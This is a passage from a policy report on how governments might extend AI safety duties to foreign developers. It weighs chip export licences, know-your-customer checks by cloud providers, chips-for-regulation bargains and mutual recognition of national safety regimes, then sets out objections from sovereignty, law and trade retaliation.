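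Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several linked sites. The Bureau adds together *linked data centres*, facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, each site is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, they total about 14.2 million TPP and need a licence. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

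The controls also cover later changes of use. A data centre in Japan might buy 2,000 chips for local banks and then, two years later, lease half of them to a laboratory in Beijing. The operator would need an American licence for the change, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American exporter. An American chip inside a Taiwanese server also remains controlled, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not cover it.

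Some data centres already had such customers when the Bureau published the rule. If they want to continue the service, they have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The Bureau cannot switch off the chips already running in Johor, but it can restrict future deliveries, and few operators can stay in business for long without new chips. Morrison Foerster consider some of the Bureau's assertions about earlier deployments open to legal challenge. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

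The Bureau also added five countries where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments of advanced chips to these countries now need a licence regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Department says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

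In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule, published as the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies and strict limits for most other countries. It would also have controlled the parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November rule removes the control on weights and most of the other provisions, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

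### What the licences ask for

These conditions determine who gets computing power, how much, and in which country, regardless of how carefully a developer tests its models. If neither Lindgate nor its parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country, Lindgate could rent 50,000 chips in Virginia without showing anyone any test results. A Chinese laboratory would trigger the licence requirement at about 760 H100s, even with an excellent testing programme.

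The conditions for selling chips directly to China come closer to a bargain. In January 2026 the Bureau agreed to consider licences for some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter certifies that the United States has enough of the product, that making it for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security procedures (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test whether the chip performs to its specifications, but this is not a safety condition on AI models, because the laboratory does not examine any model that the buyer trains.

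According to Pillsbury, another law firm, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers for use in the United States, so an exporter that supplies 200,000 chips at home could send at most 100,000 there. The firm adds that the buyer must secure the chips physically and check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and that the testing laboratory must meet conflict-of-interest rules and cannot be controlled by a company headquartered in China. Supporters of safety conditions could borrow much of this, because the Bureau has already written rules for independent testing and a safety condition would apply similar ones to a model.

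The Diffusion Rule came closest to using the language of AI safety. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule offered advanced models and large clusters of chips to buyers willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". In practice, these were mostly measures to protect data centres and model weights from theft and misuse. Cloud companies would also have had some responsibility for their customers' models. In some cases, they would have had to ask whether a customer intended to export the model it was training, and apply for a licence if the export needed one, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

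Security overlaps with safety. An American licence that requires a secure data centre serves part of the same purpose as the security duty in the EU's Article 55. But a developer could keep its weights in a secure data centre and never check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

One reason Washington has not gone further is that it has no national minimum safety standard to attach to its export licences. California and New York have such standards but cannot license exports. The EU has one too, but American companies design most of the chips and run most of the large cloud services that EU developers use. A government that wanted to make access to chips conditional on safety work would need both a standard and control of the supply, or an agreement with another government that had whichever it lacked.

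### Checks by cloud companies

Banks must find out who their customers are before handling large sums of money. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose the same for companies that rent out computing power. The US government would set a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers, and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government, which would decide what to do about them.

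Egan and Heim see controls on cloud rental as a more precise tool than limits on chip sales. A chip that has reached a foreign warehouse is hard to get back, but a cloud company can reduce a customer's computing power or suspend the account at any time. The government could therefore quickly penalize a developer that broke the rules, without having to win a case in a foreign court. Under the scheme, it would also learn which foreign developers were training large models on its companies' servers, which it needs to know before it can impose any safety duty on them.

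In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule would have shown who was training a model, but not whether anyone had tested it.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and six co-authors, takes the idea further by giving cloud companies four roles: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules against customers who break them. The paper argues that cloud companies could do much of the verification without reading customers' code and data, which are often those customers' most valuable secrets. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and it can observe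 how heavily the chips work and how much they communicate. Large training runs keep thousands of chips in constant contact for weeks, whereas answering users' questions usually involves smaller groups of chips that work independently, with demand that rises and falls during the day.

The cloud company can estimate the amount of computing from the same billing records. If Lindgate rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed, it performs about 2 × 10^25 operations. Even at full speed, it would perform only about 5 × 10^25. The company can therefore tell that the run could pass the EU's threshold but will stay below California's.

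It cannot tell from those records whether Lindgate's safety tests were any good. Cloud companies are not especially qualified to judge that, and some of them would have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so they might be asked to judge the rivals of companies they partly own. A better arrangement would leave the judgement to a safety regulator and have the cloud company check only for the regulator's certificate. It could work like this:

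1. Lindgate asks for 10,000 chips for 60 days and declares that it will train a new model.
2. The cloud company confirms who owns Lindgate and calculates that the run could exceed the threshold.
3. Lindgate supplies a certificate that a regulator has reviewed its risk assessment, its security and its plan for testing the model during and after training.
4. The cloud company compares the chips' actual use with the declaration and reports large differences.
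5. If Lindgate misses a required test, the regulator withdraws the certificate and the cloud company suspends the run.

A developer could try to evade safety conditions on cloud computing by renting from several companies, so that each sees only a modest customer. Regulators could detect much of this by combining the companies' records, although doing so across borders would require cooperation between governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats international adoption as essential for similar reasons. Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem because no outside company supervises their servers. For them, the condition has to apply when they buy the chips.

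### Chips in exchange for regulation

In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, adapts the idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The paper proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating AI development at home to reduce its risks, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and preventing countries outside the group from undercutting the first two commitments.

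Under O'Keefe's plan, each member government's own regulator would check the developers on its territory. Members would coordinate their controls on chips and other AI technology so that a developer could not avoid regulation by moving to a country with no rules. A country that refused to regulate could lose access to the hardware, while one that joined could expect a share of the benefits. The benefits matter because countries with no leading AI company may see little reason to impose rules on behalf of those that have one, and cheap access to good models would give them a reason.

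Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, part of *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, has a more formal system of checks. National regulators would supervise developers through risk assessments, approvals before training, and reports on how data centres are used. A new International AI Agency would examine the national regulators and certify those that met a common standard. Exporting countries would sell advanced chips only to countries with a certified regulator. If a government let its regulator weaken, the agency could withdraw the certificate and the country would lose its chip imports.

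Nuclear exports offer a precedent. Since 1978 American law has generally required countries without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before they can buy American reactors or fuel. A supplier can therefore make a sale depend on inspections that go well beyond the goods it sells. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors mostly measure and account for physical material, whereas Belfield's agency would have to judge whether a national regulator was competent, which governments could dispute indefinitely.

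Penalties against whole countries are also blunt. If Lindgate's home country lost its certificate, a careful hospital researcher there would lose access to new chips along with Lindgate. Lindgate could still use its existing chips for several years. But the risk of losing the certificate would give the country's government a strong reason to supervise Lindgate properly. This is probably the best feature of Belfield's plan, because it makes the one authority with full enforcement power over Lindgate responsible for the safety work.

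### Withholding chips or trading them

Some people who want to use chips for safety would withhold them rather than trade them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. His plan treats foreign laboratories differently according to where they are. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify.

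In his November essay, Amodei repeats that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Chinese laboratories would thus face pressure from diplomacy and a shortage of chips, but under the export controls he describes, they could not earn access to chips by testing their models.

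A safety condition on chips can change a developer's behaviour only if the government is willing to supply the chips when the developer complies. A developer that will be refused chips whatever it does has no reason to do safety work to get them. There is still a reasonable argument for withholding chips. If Chinese developers progress more slowly, American ones can spend longer on safety work without losing their lead. Chips sold in return for a promise of testing could also end up in military use, and the seller might not find out.

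That willingness is easier to imagine for developers outside China, and American officials could test it through their existing licensing system. They already require licences for most advanced chips going to data centres in Malaysia or Brazil that have no American parent. They could approve a shipment on condition that the operator ask for a safety certificate before renting out enough computing power to train a systemic-risk model. Limiting the condition to tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would make it fairly easy to defend against critics who might say that export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, not to supervise product testing.

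## The case for recognising other countries' safety regimes

From January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, Lindgate could have to send safety documents about the same model to the EU, South Korea, California and New York. Each government would ask much the same questions about the model's dangers and the company's security, and its officials would have no power to enter Lindgate's head office. Supporters of recognition want the government where Lindgate is based to supervise the company, and other governments to accept the result if they judge that supervision good enough.

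The main argument for recognising other countries' safety regimes concerns enforcement. A home regulator with proper powers can enter Lindgate's offices, question its engineers and get a court order if they refuse. The European Commission can only fine the company or threaten to shut it out of the market. By relying on a competent home regulator, the Commission would benefit from inspections it cannot carry out itself. The 36 people in its evaluation unit could then spend more time on developers from countries with no serious regulator.

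Recognition would also be better for security. A thorough evaluation may need access to a model's internal workings, and if ten governments each insist on that access, there are ten more places from which Lindgate's secrets could be stolen.

Finally, recognition gives governments a reason to regulate. A country can earn its developers easy access to foreign markets by passing minimum safety standards and staffing an agency to enforce them. Because these standards apply as local law, they can cover models that developers use only internally or sell elsewhere. No government has to claim power over another's territory, which removes a common cause of blocking statutes and retaliation.

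How much a country must trust another's safety regime depends on what it recognises. It can let a foreign laboratory test products against domestic rules, or accept a foreign authority's inspections in place of its own. It can also accept the foreign rules themselves, through an equivalence decision, and treat a company that follows them as compliant. Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which two countries accept each other's tests, inspections or certificates.

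### Accepting a foreign laboratory's tests

Some AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices, need a certificate from an independent assessor before they go on sale. Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessors from outside the EU to do this work if the EU has an agreement with their country. Under such an agreement, a testing company in Tokyo could certify a Japanese system for the European market. The company would apply the EU's rules, so the EU would rely on the company's competence, not on Japan's AI law.

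The EU decides which countries to make agreements with. Each foreign assessor must meet the same requirements as a European one, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. These include independence from the companies it assesses, qualified staff, confidentiality and liability insurance. In the EU's older agreements on products such as telecommunications equipment, the exporting country's government chooses the assessors, and a joint committee deals with doubts about their competence. The Commission can investigate an assessor inside the EU and have its status suspended or withdrawn, but the procedure for a foreign assessor would depend on the agreement.

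The Act's recitals encourage the Commission to seek such agreements, but none for AI appears to be in force. There is little urgency because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

Article 39 does not apply to general-purpose models like Lindgate's. The EU does not require an outside certificate for these models, even those with systemic risk, so there is no certificate for a foreign laboratory to issue.

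One way to create such certificates is to license private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that a government set the outcomes it wants, license private firms that can show they achieve them, and require AI companies to buy supervision from one of these firms. A firm could hold licences in many countries, and one country could recognise a common standard that a private regulator had tested in another. Governments would audit the private regulators and could presumably revoke the licence of one that failed. The usual worry is that a company choosing its own supervisor will choose a lenient one. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI company that would have to buy supervision under this scheme.

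Safety tests may not be reliable enough to support certificates either. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score. They also quote Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A government could still accept a foreign laboratory's results as evidence and draw its own conclusions, which would avoid some repeated testing.

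### Accepting another authority's inspections: medicine plants

European and American regulators inspect medicine factories to check that they follow "good manufacturing practice", rules on things such as cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control. For many years, they visited some of the same factories to check much the same things. The EU and the United States tried to end this duplication with an agreement that came into force in 1998. It gave them three years to assess each other's inspectors, but they never completed the assessment, and the part of the agreement on medicine inspections did not become fully operational.

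They started again in May 2014. Under the revised agreement of 2017, each side decides whether the other's authorities can inspect to the required level. An authority must have the legal power to inspect and to act on what it finds, enough money, trained inspectors, and ways of managing conflicts of interest. American officials used documents and also observed European auditors assessing the national authorities.

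The European side had only one main authority to assess, the US Food and Drug Administration, and finished in mid-2017. The Americans had 28, one for each EU member at the time. They had recognised eight by November 2017, when the arrangement began to operate, and recognised the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. The second attempt took a little over five years, and the whole effort took about 21.

Both sides kept the right to inspect plants in the other's territory when they see a need. Either can also suspend its recognition of an individual authority, but would then have to resume its own inspections in that country or find another source of assurance. This makes withdrawal fairly easy, because if the Americans lost confidence in one European agency, they could stop relying on it without ending the arrangement with the others.

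The medicines agreement shows that recognition can work between governments that do not fully trust each other at first. But it had advantages that frontier AI lacks. Both sides had decades of experience with factory inspections and already had similar manufacturing rules, so a European auditor and an American observer could visit the same plant and compare findings. Few AI regulators have carried out a compulsory inspection of a leading laboratory, so another country would have very little to observe. If a new generation of models appears each year, a five-year recognition process would also span five generations.

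### Accepting a whole regime: data protection

The EU's data-protection law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, because a company could otherwise avoid the rules by moving its servers. Lawful transfers are easiest to make to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found "adequate". Data can flow to those countries much as it does within the EU.

The Commission makes this decision after consulting the EU's data-protection authorities and the member states. It looks at the country's laws, its respect for rights, access to its courts, and whether an independent authority enforces the rules. The Court of Justice has held that the country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though it need not be identical. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it. The Court can also strike down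 the decision if someone's complaint reaches it.

The prospect of an adequacy decision can lead a country to raise its standards. Japan adopted extra binding rules for data arriving from Europe to cover gaps between the two systems, and the European Commission found Japan adequate in January 2019. Japan recognised the EU in return. The process took about two years, much less than the medicines agreement. Supporters of recognition for AI hope that governments would similarly raise their minimum safety standards to win their developers easier access to foreign markets.

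The American arrangements have gone much less smoothly. The United States has no general data-protection law like the EU's, so the Commission approved schemes in which individual American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. It approved the first, Safe Harbour, in 2000. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that the scheme did not protect his Facebook data, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval. The replacement, Privacy Shield, began in July 2016. The court struck it down in July 2020 because American surveillance law did not limit the government's access to personal data to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge that access.

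The Commission approved a third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged it, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. The General Court ruled on the facts as they stood when the Commission approved the framework, so it did not settle the effect of later events. In January 2025, for example, President Trump removed three members of a privacy oversight board that the framework partly relies on, which left the board without enough members to act.

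This history shows the risk of leaving equivalence decisions to a body with other interests at stake. The Commission had strong commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve the American schemes, and twice it approved one that failed the legal test. The errors came to light because Schrems, a private citizen, could bring a case before judges who had no trade relationship to protect. An equivalence decision on AI safety would come under the same pressures and might be harder for a citizen to challenge. Schrems could point to his own data, but very few people could show that a badly tested model in another country had affected them personally.

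A sudden loss of recognition could also be disruptive. Companies that had relied on Privacy Shield could switch to standard contracts the Commission had already written, but they had to check whether American law undermined those too. An AI developer that had relied on its home regulator would need a similar fallback, such as a fixed period to produce a full risk assessment for the AI Office.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

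If governments assess each other's safety regimes individually, the number of assessments grows quickly. Ten governments that each assess the other nine need 90 assessments, and thirty governments need 870. A single international body that assessed each country once would need only 10 assessments in the first case and 30 in the second.

This is one attraction of the plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify "jurisdictions", meaning states and their regulators, and leave individual companies to those regulators. The organization would develop minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each state had put them into law and could reliably enforce them. The plan excludes military AI. Belfield's later Secure Chips Agreement has a similar structure, with certified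 national regulators, but the plan by Trager and colleagues also includes a condition on imports.

Under their plan, a certified state would do three things:

- It would license frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 training operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
- It would refuse imports of products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified state.
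- It would refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

Enforcing the trade restrictions could be a condition of certification. Under most international agreements, governments need the political will to punish a country that breaks the rules, and each would prefer that another do it. Here, a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, so members would punish violations by default. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement tied to trade and finance do better.

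Civil aviation has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and countries with large markets can impose their own restrictions when supervision falls short. In May 2021, American officials found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. The Americans had put pressure on the government, which could fix the problem, without fining any airline.

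An import ban is harder to apply to software than to aircraft. If a German company builds a logistics program on a model from an uncertified country, a customs officer cannot detect the model by looking at the program. The authorities would need records showing where each component came from, as forestry certifiers have for timber, and a dishonest supplier could leave the model out of those records. A model that people download for private use would probably escape the ban. The chip condition would be easier to apply, but the main exporting countries would have to join.

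### A country that certifies on paper

The hardest case for any form of recognition is a government that copies the required law but does not enforce it. Suppose Lindgate's home country adopts the international standard word for word and opens an agency with four employees, who approve every model Lindgate submits. Lindgate can now sell in every member state and buy chips freely while spending almost nothing on compliance. This would be worse than no recognition, because the other countries would have stopped checking Lindgate's models themselves.

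Trager and colleagues anticipate this, and would judge enforcement separately from legislation. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how countries fight money laundering. It examines whether a country has the right laws, then scores it on eleven practical outcomes. In 2022, the Task Force reported that about three-quarters of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, but that many were much weaker at making them work.

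National AI regimes seem to have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and judged most to be relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. Many governments may therefore have an AI agency that has not yet tested a difficult model.

A competent certifying body would probably detect a regulator too small to do its job, such as an agency with four staff. It could ask how many technical staff the regulator employs, how often it has delayed a model or asked for changes, and whether it can account for the country's large chip clusters. A regulator that had approved forty models without raising any difficult questions would look suspicious.

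A more sophisticated fraud would be much harder to detect. The government could hire fifty good evaluators and privately tell them not to obstruct Lindgate, its most valuable company. The files would look complete, with long test reports and a few minor corrections. The international body would have to examine Lindgate's models itself to find out whether the evaluators had tested them honestly. Trager and colleagues generally leave such inspections to national regulators because leading AI states would fear that international inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. This makes the plan easier for the United States and China to accept, but the certifying body then has to rely on the regulators it is supposed to judge.

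Trager and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which a state could ask the international body to monitor its companies directly. This would suit small countries that cannot afford their own evaluators. States could also make trade conditional on such monitoring, but Trager and colleagues warn that imposing it would be controversial as an extraterritorial use of law and could make certification less attractive. A milder option is for the body to repeat a small random sample of each regulator's tests in the regulator's own secure facility. If it repeated one test in ten, a regulator that falsified five independent tests would have about a 41% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^5), and one that falsified twenty would have about an 88% chance.

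Certification would also be harder to enforce against large countries. Members would lose little by refusing a certificate to a small country, but refusing one to the United States would mean giving up the models that their own companies use every day, and most would look for a reason not to. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended the arrangement. Certification therefore looks most useful for stopping developers from moving to small, permissive countries, and least useful for disciplining the governments that host the leading laboratories today.

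### What exists for frontier AI in 2026

National AI institutes have been working together since 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), their network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

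In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered several languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercises were mainly meant to find out why institutes got different results and to improve their methods. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. This is useful groundwork, similar to the stage when American officials observed European auditors, but no member has to accept another's results. Scholefield, Martin and Barten would go much further and give a network of such institutes the authority to pause development, which would require a treaty.

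California's SB 53 contains a small equivalence mechanism. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting serious safety incidents if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated federal rule then meets the state's reporting duty, but it violates state law if it breaks the federal rule. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the test. The mechanism covers only incident reports and federal rules, so California could not use it to accept an assessment by the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act does not let a foreign assessment replace its duties either.

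EU law is slightly more flexible. If the provider of a systemic-risk model follows neither an approved code of practice nor a European standard, it may show compliance by "alternative adequate means". Lindgate could include in its evidence the safety framework it had published in California, but the AI Office would still assess the framework from scratch.

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. By the next day, 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government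 publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). By 25 September, it had the support of 26 countries, not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

An institution with those powers could become the kind of certifying body that Trager and colleagues describe, but the call creates no institution and does not commit its supporters to withhold anything from countries that stay outside. Without the two countries that host most of the leading developers, the supporters could certify each other and still leave out most frontier models.

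In November, President Macron's meeting in Paris produced a declaration that is closer to mutual recognition. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. Governments could accept each other's test results much more easily if they all used the same tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

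Britain's plan is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree during the country's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which may give the compact an advantage over the Finnish and Norwegian call but may also make strong wording harder to agree.

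Britain is in an odd position to lead on recognition, because it has one of the most experienced testing institutes but has yet to enact minimum safety requirements for frontier developers. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Other countries could rely on the institute's test results now, but they could not recognise Britain's requirements as equivalent to theirs until it enacts some.

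No jurisdiction appears to be bound to recognise another's frontier safety assessments. The closest candidates are the EU and the American states, which already impose overlapping duties on the same companies, but their laws would have to change before either side could accept the other's supervision. They could sensibly start with incident reports. New York requires a report within 72 hours and California generally within 15 days, so a developer that met New York's deadline would usually meet California's too. Governments could agree on one form and accept the report that arrived first, without having to trust each other's judgement about whether a model is safe.

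## The case against regulating developers abroad

Market conditions, chip licences and recognition are all ways for a country to influence what AI developers do elsewhere. Opponents think it shouldn't try, and would leave those developers to their own governments. They include the Trump administration, which objects to European rules that affect American companies, and Beijing, which objects to American rules that affect Chinese ones. Both apply their own laws abroad when it suits them. That inconsistency doesn't make their arguments wrong, and people with much less to gain make several of the same ones.

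### Each country's right to decide

How much testing is enough depends partly on how a society weighs an uncertain danger against faster growth or better medicine. Canadians can vote out their own government if it gets this balance wrong for Canada, but they have no such control over the European Commission. If ten governments can each delay a model, and its developer wants a single worldwide launch, everyone has to wait for the slowest of the ten.

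In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that Washington rejected centralised international control of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stresses sovereignty and condemns coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, but it says that companies offering AI in another country should obey that country's laws.

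The Chinese version of the objection allows for market-access conditions, which are also the best reply to the American version. A government that sets terms only for sales to its own residents leaves Canada free to set different terms. The reply is weaker when a developer cannot vary its work by country. If the EU requires a company to secure a data centre in Virginia, it is also making a decision for Virginians, though they are unlikely to object to better security.

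Sovereignty also includes a right to protection from harm that starts abroad. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a British Columbia smelter that damaged land in Washington State, and it required the smelter to limit its emissions. A country that suffered a cyberattack using a carelessly tested foreign model could make a similar argument. But the tribunal had jurisdiction only because both governments had agreed to it, and it insisted on clear evidence of serious injury. The case better supports a claim against the developer's government than an order to the developer.

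### The legal objection to the American chip rule

Legal critics of extraterritorial rules often point to the American foreign direct product rule, which applies export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. They object to the versions aimed at companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, because these can also cover ordinary goods. They have few complaints about the versions that cover weapons or other sensitive products.

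In 2023 the Commerce Department fined Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. Seagate produced the drives outside the United States, using machines made with controlled American technology. It could sell them to most customers without a licence, but Huawei was on the US Entity List. Critics question whether the sale of an ordinary hard drive from an Asian factory to a Chinese buyer is connected closely enough with the United States to justify American jurisdiction.

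The United States answers that its rules protect national security. International law lets a state regulate foreign conduct directed against its security, which lawyers call the protective principle, and trade treaties contain security exceptions. International tribunals usually defer to a government's view of its own security, but in 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that a state must invoke the exception in good faith and cannot relabel a commercial interest as a security one. Critics doubt that the United States meets this test. In 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the extension for a year when China agreed to pause its controls on rare earths.

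The bargain looks awkward for Washington, but it doesn't prove bad faith, since rare earths go into weapons and a government may trade one security interest for another. Defenders of the rule can also argue that a listed company could otherwise easily buy through a subsidiary. The rule's version for advanced chips avoids the main objection because it covers only chips the government has identified as sensitive. A safety condition limited to biological weapons and cyberattacks would fit the protective principle fairly well, but one about copyright or biased hiring would not.

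In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A court in The Hague, one of the few to examine such a claim of jurisdiction, rejected it and ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary, to deliver its equipment. The court found that the United States could not base jurisdiction over the sale on Sensor's American ownership, American security, or effects in the United States. European governments also protested the measures, and President Reagan lifted them that November.

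A similar ruling against the current rule is unlikely. The International Court of Justice would need American consent to hear the case, and the World Trade Organization's appeal body has no judges because the United States blocks appointments. American courts are reluctant to question security decisions, and in 2022 a federal appeals court read the export statute broadly. The rule may therefore remain in full effect for years while its legality is in doubt.

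### Contradictory orders to one company

A company can face two governments whose orders it cannot both obey. China has written several laws that could put a developer or cloud company in this position:

- **Data Security Law (2021).** Organisations in China may not give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The fine can reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000, if the consequences are serious.
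- **Commerce Ministry rules on foreign laws (2021).** The ministry can forbid compliance with a foreign law that it considers an unjustified restriction on Chinese trade with third countries. A Chinese company harmed by someone else's compliance can sue, though a company can ask the ministry for an exemption.
- **Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021).** Nobody may carry out, or help to carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions against Chinese citizens or organisations. Those who suffer a loss can go to court.

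Suppose the EU's AI Office asks a laboratory in Hangzhou for test records stored on servers there. If Chinese officials regard the AI Office as a law-enforcement body and refuse permission, the laboratory must either break Chinese law by handing over the records or break European law by withholding them. If its turnover is 10 billion yuan, it could be fined up to 300 million yuan in Europe and 5 million in China. The European fine is larger, but the laboratory's staff, offices and licences are in China, so it would very probably obey the Chinese authorities.

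A similar conflict may already affect Chinese developers. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but none of the Chinese laboratories has, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The article suggests that a laboratory that signed and promoted its models in Europe could invite Chinese limits on exporting model weights, while one that did not sign would face closer European scrutiny. This explanation is an inference, and the laboratories may simply not have thought the code worth the trouble.

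Supporters of regulating foreign developers reply that companies facing such conflicts usually obey the country whose market they need more. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Total and Maersk left Iran anyway, because they had far more to lose in America. This tendency helps a regulator with a large market, but the company still faces conflicting laws. A better answer is to send requests through the developer's home government, which can approve the transfer of data if it is willing to cooperate.

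### Retaliation

A government that considers a foreign rule unfair can punish industries that have nothing to do with AI. For example, the United States might respond to a European rule about chatbots by imposing a tariff on French wine.

American complaints about digital rules predate President Trump's return to office. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) cites US government trade reports from 2023 and 2024 that noted AI regulation could distort trade. Trump has since made much more specific threats. In February 2025 he told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept such measures and to limit exports of American chips to them.

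In December 2025 the EU fined the social network X €120 million under its law on online content. The US Trade Representative's office then named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, including SAP, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department imposed entry bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. In February 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs, the Trade Representative said he expected new investigations to cover discrimination against American technology companies.

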